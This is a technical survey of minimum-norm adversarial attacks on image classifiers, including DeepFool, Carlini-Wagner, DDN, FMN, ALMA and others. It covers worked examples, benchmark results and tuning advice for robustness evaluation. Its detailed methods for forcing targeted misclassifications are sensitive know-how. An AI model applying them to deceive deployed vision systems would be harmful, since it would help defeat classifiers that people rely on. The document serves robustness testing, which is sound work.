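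DeepFool usually needed fewer than three steps. On a small network for MNIST digits, its changes averaged 20% of the image's norm and took 110 milliseconds each to compute, compared with 25% and more than four seconds for the penalty method of Szegedy and colleagues. But Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues warn that DeepFool is greedy and may not find the minimum. Each step is the shortest one from the current image according to the linear estimate, but the steps can point in different directions, so the total change to the original image can be larger than necessary.

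Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues measured this detour. Where the boundary is smooth, the shortest untargeted change meets it at a right angle, so the cosine of the angle between the change and the perpendicular should be 1. For DeepFool on CIFAR-10 photographs, the cosine was 0.89 on LeNet, a small early network, but only 0.14 on the more complex ResNet-18. Their own attack, SuperDeepFool, corrects the total change each time DeepFool crosses the boundary by keeping only the part perpendicular to the boundary there. This raised the cosine on ResNet-18 to 0.72.

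DeepFool also overshoots the boundary. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, shortening each change to the minimum that still fooled the network, without altering its direction, reduced the L2 norm from 0.19 to 0.16. SuperDeepFool with the same final adjustment reached 0.09, so most of DeepFool's excess came from moving in the wrong direction.

### Giving DeepFool a target

The original DeepFool is untargeted because it moves toward whichever boundary appears nearest and stops at any new label. In the three-class example, it would go to B and stop. *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) says that DeepFool cannot be used for targeted attacks, but later researchers have adapted it for them.

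In *Tailoring Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Targeted Class Manipulation*, Labib, Mondal and Manab (2023) made two main changes. Their version always steps towards the estimated boundary between the original class and the target, and continues until the classifier outputs the target. Each step takes less computation because their version no longer compares all the classes.

This version has no term for a third class that outscores the target. In the example, its first step leads to (0.36, 0.48), where A and T tie but B scores higher. The gap between A and T is now zero, so the next step has length zero. A small overshoot lets the method continue, but only along the same line, because the gradients of a linear classifier are constant. On that line, T first ties with B at (0.6, 0.8), which has a norm of 1.0, 49% above the true minimum. Switching to the boundary between B and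 T after the first step would reach (0.6, 0.48), which has a norm of 0.768, still 15% above the minimum. In a neural network the gradients change from step to step, so the path may bend towards the target sooner.

On ImageNet photographs with random targets, Labib and colleagues reached the target for 97% of images on ResNet50 and 89% on a vision transformer. They required the classifier to give the target a probability of at least 95%. This pushes the image well past the boundary, so their changes are larger than the targeted distance.

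Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues also tested a targeted version of SuperDeepFool on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. It succeeded on 98.2% of them with a median L2 norm of 0.22, twice the untargeted version's 0.11. DDN, an attack that adjusts the size of the change at each step, succeeded on every image with a median of 0.25. The researchers leave the cause of SuperDeepFool's failures to future work. As in the example, the cause may be that their correction uses only the boundary between the original class and the target. The smallest targeted change in the example isn't perpendicular to either of the planes that meet there (the cosine is 0.89 for both). So although a right angle is a useful sign of a good untargeted result, a correct targeted result may lack one.

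### Solving for all the classes at once

*JMA* (Tondi, Guo and colleagues, 2025), short for "Jacobian-induced Mahalanobis distance attack", accounts for every rival class. The Jacobian, J, is a table of gradients with one row per logit and one column per pixel value. If the network is linear near the image, a perturbation δ changes the logits by d = Jδ.

Many perturbations can produce the same movement d. The shortest of them has the squared norm

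dᵀ (JJᵀ)⁻¹ d

provided that no row of J is a combination of the others. The square root of this expression is a Mahalanobis distance, a distance that counts some directions as longer than others. Here the length of a movement in the logits reflects the pixel change needed to produce it. If raising one logit by 1 takes a pixel change of norm 0.1 and raising another by 1 takes 0.5, the second movement counts as five times as long.

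The attack then looks for the point in the target's region that can be reached with the smallest change to the input. This is the same quadratic programme as in the linear case. Tondi and colleagues rewrite it as a search for non-negative multipliers, one per rival class, which standard software can carry out. In the three-class example, their final formula gives multipliers of 0.075 and 0.09375, which yield the correct answer of (0.6, 0.3).

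In a real network, the change calculated from the linear approximation may miss the target. If it does, JMA takes a small step in that direction, recomputes the Jacobian and tries again. When an attempt succeeds, a binary search shortens the last step. Like DeepFool, JMA minimises each new step from the current image, not the total change from the original, so the "nearly optimal" in the paper's title applies only to the linear approximation. JMA also ignores the pixel limits during the calculation and enforces them afterwards by clipping.

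The earlier version of the paper, *JMA* (2024), includes detailed results for a network that recognises German traffic signs. The test used 200 correctly classified images, each with a random target, and compared JMA with the Carlini and Wagner attack. The times are averages per image.

| Attack | Reached the target | Distortion | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| JMA, small steps | 81% | 0.00016 | 7.4 s |
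| JMA, large steps | 98% | 0.00043 | 2.5 s |
| Carlini–Wagner, up to 500 iterations | 55% | 0.000058 | 233 s |
| Carlini–Wagner, up to 5,000 iterations | 82% | 0.000079 | 1,885 s |

JMA was about 250 times faster than the Carlini–Wagner attack at similar success rates (81% and 82%), but its distortion was twice as high. The paper calls this measure the mean square error, but its printed formula is a root mean square. JMA's L2 norms were roughly 1.4 times as large if the name is correct and 2 times as large if the formula is correct. The distortions are averaged over successful attacks only, so the two averages may cover different images. The Carlini–Wagner attack can also succeed more than 82% of the time on ordinary networks. In untargeted tests on CIFAR-10, Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues gave it 90,000 gradient computations per image and it never failed. JMA is therefore useful as a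 quick first estimate of the smallest targeted change on an ordinary classifier, but it doesn't replace slower attacks.

Tondi and colleagues expected this, because concentrating on the target's logit is close to optimal when each class has its own logit. JMA has a clearer advantage on classifiers that represent each class by a string of plus and minus ones across many outputs and choose the class whose string best matches those outputs. An attacker has to change several outputs together to fool these classifiers. On a traffic-sign classifier of this kind, JMA reached the target for 98% of images in about 9 seconds each. The Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded on at most 31%, and an attack designed for such classifiers reached 93% but took 2,313 seconds per image.

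The number of steps also shows how far the linear approximation holds. On a CIFAR-10 classifier with the same kind of output, the first full attempt usually succeeded, but the ordinary traffic-sign network needed about ten small steps first, even at the fastest setting.

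## Trading distance against misclassification: L-BFGS and Carlini-Wagner

DeepFool and JMA keep each step short, but neither directly minimises the total change to the original image. A penalty method does. It drops the requirement that the classifier output the target class, and instead adds a charge for falling short of it:

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · loss(x + δ) subject to 0 ≤ xᵢ + δᵢ ≤ 1 for every i

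The loss is large when the target class scores far below the leading class, and it falls as the gap narrows. The constant c sets how much extra distance a given reduction in the loss is worth. Because the label is no longer a constraint, gradient descent can search by repeatedly shifting the image slightly in the direction that lowers the sum fastest. The remaining difficulty is choosing c.

### The penalty idea on one boundary

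In the three-class example, the boundary between classes A and T lay at a distance of 0.6. Ignore class B for now. Along the straight line to that boundary, A's lead starts at 3 and shrinks by 5 per unit of distance s, so the penalty problem is:

minimise s² + c · max(3 − 5s, 0)

Before the image reaches the boundary, increasing the distance s raises the first term at a rate of 2s and lowers the second at a rate of 5c. The sum therefore stops falling at s = 2.5c, unless the image reaches the boundary first.

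| c | Final distance s | A's remaining lead | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 1.75 | Fails |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Fails |
| 0.24 | 0.6 | 0 | Reaches the boundary |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0 | Reaches the boundary |
| 100 | 0.6 | 0 | Reaches the boundary |

The attack fails when c is below 0.24. For any c of at least 0.24, it gives the exact answer, because the loss is zero beyond the boundary and going further would only add distance.

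The threshold for c is 2g / ‖w‖₂², where g is the lead and ‖w‖₂ is the steepness. It differs between images and between classifiers, so no single value of c suits them all. To include class B again, the loss only has to measure the lead of whichever rival is ahead, so it becomes the largest of 3 − 3δ₁ − 4δ₂, 2.4 − 4δ₁ and 0. For any c of at least 0.3375, the minimum of the full objective is then at (0.6, 0.3), the correct answer that targeted DeepFool missed.

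Szegedy and colleagues point out that the penalty method is exact when the loss is convex but only approximate for a neural network, where gradient descent can settle in a local minimum that isn't the global one. The size of c affects which minimum it finds. If c is large, the first steps follow the direction in which the loss falls fastest and distance has little effect, so the image may cross the boundary far from the point nearest the original image.

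Carlini and Wagner saw this on MNIST when they tried values of c from 0.01 to 100. Their attack rarely succeeded when c was below 0.1. It always succeeded when c was above 1, but with larger changes than necessary. The smallest c that worked was a good choice but not always the best one, giving a distance within 5% of the best distance for 70% of images and within 30% for 98% of them.

### The L-BFGS version

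Szegedy and colleagues ran the search with L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser that uses recent gradients to estimate a function's curvature. They used a version that keeps every pixel between 0 and 1. The usual loss for this attack is the cross-entropy, −log p_t, where p_t is the classifier's probability for the target class. After each run, the attack adjusts c and repeats the search, looking for the smallest change to the image that still produces the target label.

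"Intriguing properties of neural networks" multiplies the distance by c instead of the loss, which is easy to miss when comparing papers. It describes a search for the minimum c, but with c in that position, the smallest change comes from the largest c that still produces the target class.

Cross-entropy makes the choice of c more delicate. With c back on the loss, the linear example becomes:

minimise s² + c · log(1 + exp(3 − 5s))

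This lands on the boundary only when c is exactly 0.48. At ten times that value, the image stops at a distance of 1.07, which is 78% too far. The cross-entropy keeps falling as the target's probability approaches 1, so a large c keeps pushing the image after it has crossed the boundary.

### The Carlini-Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner replaced the cross-entropy with a loss that uses the logits:

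f(x′) = max( max over i ≠ t of zᵢ(x′) − z_t(x′), −κ )

Here x′ is the altered image and κ is a confidence parameter, which is zero in a minimum-norm attack. The loss is then the highest score among the other classes minus the target's score, or zero if that difference is negative. It is the same loss as in the linear example with all three classes.

The attack also has to keep pixel values between 0 and 1, and Carlini and Wagner considered three ways to do this. One is to clip the image after every step, but this can disrupt optimisers that carry information from one step to the next, because clipping changes the image after the optimiser has updated it. Another is to clip the image only inside the loss, but the search can then get stuck. Once a pixel value is far above 1, small changes to it don't affect the loss, so its gradient is zero and doesn't move it back into range.

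They chose the third way, a change of variables. The attack searches over a new number wᵢ for each pixel value and computes the altered value as

xᵢ + δᵢ = ½ (tanh(wᵢ) + 1)

Tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so every wᵢ gives a valid pixel value and no clipping is necessary. As a side effect, very dark and very bright pixels respond slowly to changes in w. A pixel with value v changes at a rate of 2v(1 − v) per unit of w, which is 0.5 for a mid-grey pixel but about 0.02 for a pixel at 0.01.

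For a given c, the attack then runs Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each variable using running averages of past gradients. In Carlini and Wagner's tests, gradient descent with or without momentum found equally good solutions, but Adam converged much faster. In 92% of cases, it came within 5% of its final result in the first 1,000 of 10,000 steps.

An outer loop adjusts c by binary search, trying a smaller value after a success and a larger one after a failure. Since the smallest successful c doesn't always give the smallest change, the program should keep the successful image from the whole search that is closest to the original. Cinà and colleagues found that many attack implementations instead return the last image they reach, even if an earlier one was closer.

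Gradient descent can end in a poor local minimum. To reduce this risk, Carlini and Wagner restart it from several random points in a ball around the original image. The ball's radius is the distance from the original image to the closest adversarial example found so far.

### Rounding to whole grey levels

An image file normally stores each pixel value as a whole number from 0 to 255, but the search treats it as continuous, so Carlini and Wagner round the result to the nearest whole levels at the end. Rounding matters more for smaller perturbations. Their attack on Inception v3, an ImageNet network, needed a perturbation with an L2 norm of about 1 for a random target. The network takes 299 × 299 × 3 = 268,203 values, so a perturbation with a norm of 1, spread evenly, would change each value by 0.0019 on a scale from 0 to 1. Half a grey level is 0.00196, so rounding would erase the perturbation.

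Perturbations vary from pixel to pixel, so rounding removes only part of them, but it can still push an image back across the boundary. When it does, the attack searches the whole-number images by changing one pixel value at a time until the classifier assigns the target label again. In Carlini and Wagner's experiments, this search never failed. They counted an attack as successful only if it worked after rounding, and anyone who reports a distance should also measure it on the rounded image.

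### What the confidence parameter buys

A positive κ makes the loss keep falling until the target's score exceeds every other class's by κ. On the linear boundary, the required distance becomes (3 + κ)/5, so setting κ to 5 raises it from 0.6 to 1.6. The result is the smallest change that gives the target a lead of κ. Because this condition is stricter than giving the target the label, its size is a valid but loose upper bound on the targeted distance.

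In return, the altered image can withstand small disturbances such as rounding and can pass a minimum-probability threshold. For a threshold of 95%, a lead of 5.2 over every rival is enough with ten classes, and 9.9 is enough with 1,000. Carlini and Wagner used values of κ up to 40 to make images that would also fool a second model.

A given κ is a stricter requirement when the logits are smaller in scale. Multiplying all the logits by ten reduces the lead that κ = 5 requires to 0.5 on the original scale. Distances measured at κ = 5 on different networks may therefore not be comparable. A report should at least state the κ used, as *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2017) does by listing success rates and distortions for each confidence level.

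### Seven losses and three ways to handle pixel limits

To choose their loss, Carlini and Wagner tested seven losses with each of the three ways of handling pixel limits. They ran every combination on 1,000 random cases, with 20 rounds of binary search over c and 10,000 Adam steps in each round. They report the figures for MNIST and say that CIFAR-10 gave the same ranking. The table shows the average L2 distance for random targets, with the success rate in brackets.

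| Loss | Change of variables | Clipping inside the loss | Clipping after each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 4.35 (100%) | 5.21 (100%) | 4.11 (100%) |
| Strongest rival's probability minus the target's | 3.22 (44%) | 8.99 (63%) | 15.06 (74%) |
| The same difference, smoothed | 3.47 (44%) | 9.55 (63%) | 15.84 (74%) |
| Shortfall of the target's probability below 0.5 | 4.03 (55%) | 7.49 (71%) | 7.60 (71%) |
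| Logarithm of the target's probability | 3.58 (100%) | 4.20 (100%) | 3.47 (100%) |
| Strongest rival's logit minus the target's | 3.47 (100%) | 4.11 (100%) | 3.41 (100%) |
| The same difference, smoothed | 3.53 (100%) | 4.14 (100%) | 3.43 (100%) |

These distances are useful only for ranking the losses. The paper reports distances about half as large in its main results for digits and doesn't explain the difference. The averages also leave out failed attacks. The lowest figure in the table, 3.22, comes from a loss that failed on 56% of cases, presumably the harder ones.

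Among the losses that never failed, the difference in logits gave the smallest distance in every column. The method used to keep pixel values in the valid range mattered less. For the logit difference, clipping after each step did 2% better than the change of variables that Carlini and Wagner adopted.

Carlini and Wagner say that the best and worst losses differ in quality by a factor of three, and that cross-entropy is the worst. Their figures don't support the second claim. With the change of variables, cross-entropy always succeeded and gave distances 25% larger than the logit difference did. The big gaps came from the losses that use raw probabilities. With either form of clipping, the worst of these gave average distances between two and five times those of the logit difference.

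Their explanation starts from the softmax. Along a straight line from an original image to an adversarial one, the target's logit rises almost linearly (the correlation was above 0.9 on the first 1,000 test images of both data sets). Its probability therefore follows an S-shaped curve, almost flat at first and then steep. If the target's logit starts 15 below that of a single rival class, a small change in the logits affects the target's probability about 800,000 times less at the original image than at the decision boundary.

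No fixed c works well on such a curve. c must be very large to move the image from its starting point, but then the loss outweighs the distance term once the curve steepens. Carlini and Wagner measured an average gradient of 2⁻²⁰ around the original image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example. For the loss based on the shortfall below 0.5, the average c was a million.

They apply this argument to cross-entropy as well, but it fits less well there because taking the logarithm of the target's probability removes the flatness. With the target 15 logits behind, −log p_t is about as steep as the logit difference. The weakness of cross-entropy shows up later, when it keeps falling past the boundary. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, add that cross-entropy has no upper limit and so can dominate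 the sum. They also describe a problem that resembles the flat curve. An untargeted attack tries to raise the cross-entropy of the correct class, which starts near zero and grows by several orders of magnitude during the search, so it is hard to find a suitable step size.

It is also unclear what the cross-entropy row measured. As printed in Carlini and Wagner's paper, the cross-entropy loss has the wrong sign, and the log-probability loss takes the logarithm of a number that is never positive. If the intended log-probability loss is −log(2p_t), which is zero when p_t is 0.5, then it equals the cross-entropy minus a constant. The log-probability loss came within about 3% of the best loss. The experiment is therefore strong evidence for using logits instead of raw probabilities, but weak evidence against cross-entropy. One of the attacks in the L2 test suites that Scionis and colleagues assembled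 in 2026 still uses cross-entropy.

Computing the loss directly from the logits also avoids a problem with any loss that passes through the softmax. When the logits are very large, the softmax gradient can be so small that 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to zero. L-BFGS failed for this reason on networks protected by defensive distillation, while the Carlini-Wagner attack still worked.

### What the search over c costs

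Running thousands of steps for each of many values of c takes a lot of computation. In 2018, Rony and colleagues timed the Carlini-Wagner attack with nine values of c and up to 10,000 steps for each, stopping early when possible. They ran untargeted attacks on 1,000 images from each data set.

| Images | Batch size | Gradient computations per batch | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,000 | 54,007 | 14 minutes |
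| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 36,009 | 30 minutes |
| ImageNet | 50 | 21,309 | 35.5 hours |

The ImageNet figure works out to about two minutes per image on a single GTX 1080 Ti graphics card. This is fast enough for someone who wants to alter one picture, but it is a serious obstacle for a developer who wants to test many models or use the attack during training.

The search over c is hard to shorten because the best value varies so much between images. On MNIST, Rony and colleagues found that it ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of 65,536. Networks trained on attacked images often needed a higher c. This fits the linear threshold of 2g / ‖w‖₂², since such training tends to make a network less steep.

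Limiting the attack to too few steps lowers its success rate most on hard targets. Rony and colleagues also ran targeted attacks with only 100 steps, after tuning the settings for the shorter run. For the hardest target of each MNIST digit, the attack succeeded on 69.9% of images when it divided the steps among four values of c, and on 31.7% when it used them all on one value. The full attack succeeded on every image. An assessor who used the short version might conclude that a particular harmful error was impossible when it was only hard to find.

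A more moderate cut in the number of steps seems safe on many models. Rony, Granger and colleagues (2020), in *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks*, compared 1,000 with 10,000 steps per value of c in untargeted runs. Both gave a median distance of 0.40 on CIFAR-10 and 0.57 on ImageNet.

But more steps don't fix every failure. On one robust MNIST network, the Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded on only 3% of images, and the longer runs barely changed its overall success rate on digits. The 2020 paper doesn't give a cause, but it notes that the logit difference depends on the scale of the logits, and that extreme scaling can prevent an attack from getting useful gradients.

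The same paper introduced ALMA, an attack that keeps the penalty but adjusts its weight during a single run. The weight rises until the attack succeeds, then falls. A moving average smooths these adjustments because sudden jumps made the perturbation larger. ALMA also divides the difference in logits by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits, so that rescaling the logits has no effect.

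With 1,000 steps, ALMA succeeded on every image in the untargeted tests, even on the network that had defeated the Carlini-Wagner attack. Its median distance was 0.38 on CIFAR-10 and 0.35 on ImageNet. The full Carlini-Wagner attack needed between 67,000 and 86,000 forward passes per image, depending on the data set, and its ImageNet distance was still more than 60% larger than ALMA's. So the Carlini-Wagner attack can produce distances well above the true minimum even when it succeeds almost every time.

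The Carlini-Wagner attack is less prominent in later benchmarks. Cinà and colleagues allowed each attack 2,000 forward and backward passes per image, so they had to reduce the attack's default settings. It didn't make the top five for the L2 norm on either CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, though it might have ranked differently with its usual budget. Scionis and colleagues left it out of their pool of attacks but included ALMA in all three of their L2 test suites.

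## Adjusting the size of the change at each step

The constant c controls the size of the change only indirectly, so the Carlini-Wagner attack has to run again for each new value of c. Later attacks avoid these repeated runs by making adjustments during a single run. Several of them set the size directly, shrinking the change a little at each step if the classifier gives the image the target label and enlarging it a little if it doesn't.

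### DDN

DDN, short for "decoupled direction and norm", comes from the 2018 paper by Rony and colleagues. The gradient determines the direction of the change, and a simple rule sets its length. The attack begins at the original image with δ = 0 and a norm ε = 1. In a targeted run, each step has five parts:

1. Use the gradient of the cross-entropy to find the direction that raises the target's probability fastest.
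2. Rescale this direction to length α, the step size, and add it to δ.
3. Multiply ε by 1 − γ if the image from the previous step has the target label, and by 1 + γ if it doesn't.
4. Rescale δ to length ε, which projects the altered image onto a sphere of radius ε around the original.
5. Clip every pixel value to between 0 and 1 and, if the result has to be a valid image file, round it to a whole grey level.

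After the last step, the attack returns the closest image that had the target label.

Rescaling the gradient avoids the difficulty of finding a suitable step size for the cross-entropy. Rony and colleagues keep γ at 0.05 and reduce α from 1 to 0.01 over the run, so the direction changes a lot at first and only slightly at the end.

The earlier example shows how the norm behaves if we ignore class B and assume that δ points straight at the boundary between classes A and T, at 0.6.

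| Step | Norm ε | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.050 | Target |
| 2 | 0.998 | Target |
| 6 | 0.812 | Target |
| 11 | 0.629 | Target |
| 12 | 0.597 | Original |
| 13 | 0.627 | Target |
| 14 | 0.596 | Original |
| 47 | 0.601 | Target |

The first step increases the norm to 1.05 because the original image doesn't have the target label. Eleven shrinking steps then take it just below 0.6. From there the norm alternates between the two sides of the boundary. Each pair of steps multiplies it by 1.05 × 0.95 = 0.9975, or 1 − γ², so the successful norms fall slowly from 0.627 to 0.601. The next pair gives 0.599, which fails, so the norm grows twice in a row and the cycle starts again. The attack returns a change with norm 0.601, which is 0.2% larger than necessary.

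The right value of γ depends on the number of steps. The smallest change an image file can hold is one pixel value moving by one grey level, and a change to one pixel value of just under 1.5/255 rounds to this. For the size of the change to shrink from 1 to 1.5/255 within 100 steps, γ has to be about 0.05.

On 1,000 MNIST digits, 100 steps of untargeted DDN gave an average perturbation norm of 1.456. The Carlini-Wagner attack reached 1.396, about 4% less, but used about 54,000 gradient computations, while DDN used 100 and took 1.5 seconds. In targeted runs, DDN's average norm was 2.5% larger than Carlini-Wagner's for the hardest target of each MNIST digit and 7% larger for the hardest target of each CIFAR-10 photograph. Both attacks reached every target.

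The attack needed more steps on ImageNet. For the hardest of 100 sampled targets, the average norm of the change was 1.71 after 100 steps and 1.22 after 1,000. Carlini and Wagner had reported 2.22, but on a different sample of photographs.

Unlike the targeted version of DeepFool, DDN accounts for every rival class, because the target's probability depends on all the logits. However, the point on a sphere where the target is most probable isn't always the point where its lead over its strongest rival is largest. In the three-class example, the point where T is most probable is classified as T only once the sphere's radius reaches 0.682. The true targeted distance is 0.671, so DDN can settle on a perturbation about 2% larger than necessary.

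### FMN and APGD_min

Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, developed FMN from DDN. It solves the same problem for four norms, L0, L1, L2 and L-infinity, and can aim at a particular class. It differs from DDN in five ways:

- Its loss is the logit difference, as in the Carlini-Wagner attack, so it can reach the correct point in the three-class example.
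- It doesn't need a starting norm. Until it first succeeds, it sets ε to the current norm plus an estimate of the remaining distance, which is the target's shortfall divided by the norm of its gradient.
- It projects δ only if δ is longer than ε, so the change can also be shorter.
- Both γ and α shrink during the run, which damps the oscillation around the boundary.
- It can start from an image of the target class instead of the original. Ten rounds of binary search between the two images then find a point near the boundary.

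The distance estimate saves many steps. In the three-class example, T's score starts 3 below A's, and the gap closes at a rate of 5 per unit of distance, so the first estimate is 3/5 = 0.6. With a step size of 1, the first step leads to (0.36, 0.48), where B scores highest. T's score is now 0.96 below B's, and this gap closes at a rate of 4, so the estimate rises by 0.96/4 = 0.24 to 0.84. The second step reaches (0.79, 0.28), which the classifier labels T. After that, FMN only has to shrink the change.

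Pintor and colleagues compared four attacks in targeted runs on seven networks. The table gives the median L2 norm and, in brackets, the number of forward passes an attack took to come within 10% of the value it reached after 1,000.

| Network | Carlini-Wagner | Brendel-Bethge | DDN | FMN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, ordinary training | 2.33 (100) | 2.27 (21) | 2.29 (12) | 2.28 (11) |
| Digits, trained on L-infinity attacks | 6.97 (913) | 2.04 (61) | 2.20 (149) | 1.89 (136) |
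| Digits, trained on L2 attacks | 3.54 (469) | 3.23 (20) | 3.27 (26) | 3.19 (16) |
| Digits, trained for provable robustness | Failed | 1.79 (692) | 1.33 (670) | 1.85 (188) |
| CIFAR-10, trained on L-infinity attacks | 1.08 (56) | 1.07 (26) | 1.09 (18) | 1.03 (25) |
| The same, with extra training data | 1.27 (144) | 1.26 (27) | 1.29 (19) | 1.21 (29) |
| CIFAR-10, trained on L2 attacks | 1.38 (42) | 1.38 (29) | 1.39 (18) | 1.38 (13) |

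On most networks, FMN and DDN got close to their final values within 30 passes, but quick convergence doesn't guarantee a small distance. On the digit network with provable robustness, FMN took 188 passes to settle, and its norm was 39% above DDN's. Pintor and colleagues suggest that noisy gradients and flat regions around the original images may slow FMN's first steps on such networks.

The comparison puts the Carlini-Wagner attack at a disadvantage, because it normally takes tens of thousands of passes. The counts also exclude the computation used for tuning. Pintor and colleagues ran every attack 10 to 16 times to find the best settings for each image.

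Scionis and colleagues introduced APGD_min in 2026. It adapts APGD, a fixed-budget attack from AutoAttack, in a similar way. It estimates the first radius from the gradient, as FMN does, then shrinks the radius after a success and expands it after a failure. The step size grows and shrinks with the radius. At checkpoints during the run, the attack can halve the step size and return to the best image so far. It works for the L1, L2 and L-infinity norms and can target a chosen class.

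### Following the decision boundary

A second group of attacks stays close to the decision boundary and slides along it towards the original image. Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2019), in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, start from an image that already has the target label, usually a real one. Binary search between this image and the original finds the boundary. Each later step δ then solves a small optimisation problem:

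minimise ‖x − x′ − δ‖₂ subject to b·δ = c, ‖δ‖₂² ≤ r and 0 ≤ x′ᵢ + δᵢ ≤ 1 for every i

Here x′ is the current image and b, computed from the gradient, is the direction perpendicular to the boundary. The number c (unrelated to the penalty constant) is chosen so that the step lands on the estimated boundary. The limit r keeps the step short enough for this estimate to hold and is the only setting that needs tuning.

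This attack, known as Brendel-Bethge, can target a chosen class, but the targeted criterion printed in the paper compares the target only with the original class. In the three-class example, that criterion would lead to (0.36, 0.48), where B scores highest. A program should therefore compare the target with the highest-scoring other class.

Brendel and colleagues tested attacks on six networks, tuning each attack extensively. On a digit network trained to resist L-infinity attacks, their attack had a median targeted norm of 1.70, compared with 2.22 for DDN and 4.79 for Carlini-Wagner. On an ordinary ImageNet network, the medians were 0.40 for their attack, 0.64 for DDN and 0.44 for Carlini-Wagner, so DDN doesn't always beat Carlini-Wagner on large images.

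Solving an optimisation problem at every step takes time. In Pintor and colleagues' targeted runs on the ordinary digit network, Brendel-Bethge took 26 milliseconds per pass and DDN took 3.4. On the larger CIFAR-10 networks, where each pass takes longer, Brendel-Bethge took only about twice as long as DDN. The software may also be fragile. When Rony and colleagues tried to include Brendel-Bethge in their 2020 tests of ALMA, the official implementations kept crashing.

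FAB follows the boundary without needing an image of another class to start from. Like DeepFool, it treats the network as linear and finds the nearest estimated boundary. It projects both the current image and the original onto this boundary, then moves to a weighted average of the two projections. In Croce and Hein's MNIST and CIFAR-10 tests, the projection of the original had a weight of at most 0.1. This small pull towards the original corrects DeepFool's tendency to drift away from it. Whenever the label changes, FAB moves 10% of the way back to the original image and continues from there. At the end, it makes three quick attempts to shorten the best change along a straight line.

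FAB has no step size to tune, and rescaling the logits doesn't affect it. But it solves only the untargeted problem, even in its "targeted" version, so Pintor and colleagues left it out of their targeted tests. With ten classes, 100 steps of the standard version take about 200 forward passes and 1,000 backward passes.

### Adjusting the penalty during the run

Primal-dual attacks, such as ALMA, keep the penalty but change its weight during the attack. ALMA takes each new weight from the penalty's slope at the current image, and the slope is steeper when the image falls short of the target. It then smooths the weight with a moving average, which in a 1,000-step run keeps 90% of the old weight and adds 10% of the new one. On one digit, this smoothing reduced the final norm from 2.13 to 1.71.

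If ALMA hasn't yet succeeded and is making little progress, it also makes the penalty 20% steeper every ten steps. It solves the minimum-norm problem for the L1 and L2 norms and for several measures of visible difference, and it can target a chosen class with a modified loss. Shorter runs are sometimes much weaker. In untargeted tests on digits, ALMA's median L2 norm was 2.38 after 100 steps and 1.61 after 1,000, while on CIFAR-10 the norm was only about 5% larger after 100 steps than after 1,000.

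*PDPGD* (Matyasko and Chau, 2021) describes the problem as a game between two players. The first changes the image to reduce a weighted sum of the norm and a smooth loss. The second sets the weights based only on the classifier's label, putting more weight on the loss when that label is not the attacker's target and less when it is. PDGD, the simpler of the paper's two attacks, updates the image and the weights at every step using ordinary gradients.

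PDPGD extends the method to norms that have no usable gradient, such as L0. It takes a gradient step on the loss alone and then reduces the norm with a formula called a proximal operator. For the L2 norm, this formula shortens the change δ by the step size times the weight on the norm. If that product is 0.05, a change of length 0.6 shrinks to 0.55, and one shorter than 0.05 becomes zero.

Both attacks can be targeted by counting a change as successful only if the classifier assigns the target label. Matyasko and Chau tested them only as untargeted attacks. The table gives their L2 results for 1,000 digit images, including the average norm of the successful changes.

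| Attack | Time | Norm, ordinary network | Norm, network trained on L-infinity attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | 3,758 s | 1.01 | 2.08 |
| DDN, 10,000 steps | 254 s | 1.00 | 1.71 |
| Brendel-Bethge | 328 s | 1.01 | 1.40 |
| FAB, 100 restarts | 2,974 s | 0.99 | 1.12 |
| Primal-dual, 10 restarts | 122 s | 0.98 | 1.11 |
| Primal-dual, 100 restarts | 965 s | 0.98 | 1.06 |

The choice of attack hardly affected the size (norm) of the perturbation on the ordinary network, but on the network trained to resist attacks, the Carlini-Wagner attack's perturbation was almost twice as large as the smallest one found.

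### Choosing a method and its settings

For an ordinary classifier, DDN or FMN gives a good first estimate of a targeted distance in a few hundred steps. Testing a classifier trained to resist attacks requires at least two attacks that work differently, such as FMN and ALMA, both aimed at the same class. Brendel-Bethge also helps when gradients near the original image are flat, because it starts away from that image. FAB is unsuitable when it matters which wrong label the classifier assigns.

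Scionis and colleagues' largest L2 test suite also combines methods. Of its 12,000 forward and backward passes per image, 6,100 go to PDGD, 3,000 to ALMA and 2,900 to two versions of APGD_min. DDN and FMN were available but received none. Scionis and colleagues chose this split to find any misclassification, so it might not be the best one for a specific target class.

When an attack method is poorly chosen, its results differ widely from those of other attacks on the same images and targets, as with 6.97 and 1.89 in Pintor and colleagues' comparison. The smaller figure is the better estimate of the smallest change needed, provided that the classifier gives the changed image the target label.

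DDN's starting norm should be of the same order of magnitude as the expected distance to the boundary. If the true distance is 0.15, a run that starts at 1 needs 38 of its 100 steps to shrink the norm. A start that is far too low can make the attack fail. For example, if pixel values run from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, a boundary at 0.6 moves to 153, and a norm that starts at 1 needs 104 steps to grow that large, more than the 100 available. A norm that is still steadily growing or shrinking when the run ends is a sign of a bad start or too few steps. For ALMA, Rony and colleagues recommend a first step of about a tenth of the expected distance.

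When an attack starts from an image of the target class, the choice of image can affect the result. Brendel and colleagues used the closest such image in their data, while Pintor and colleagues picked images at random. This may partly explain why the same attack on what appears to be the same digit network gave a median of 1.70 in the first study and 2.04 in the second. If the result changes a lot with the starting image, the attack needs to be run from more images.

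If the step is too large, the image keeps crossing the boundary, and the attack alternates between success and failure without improving the best distance. If the step is too small, the distance is still falling when the run ends, or the image never reaches the target class. Reasonable first values are 1, 5 and 10 for FMN and 1, 0.1 and 0.01 for PDGD, with the step shrinking during the run in both cases.

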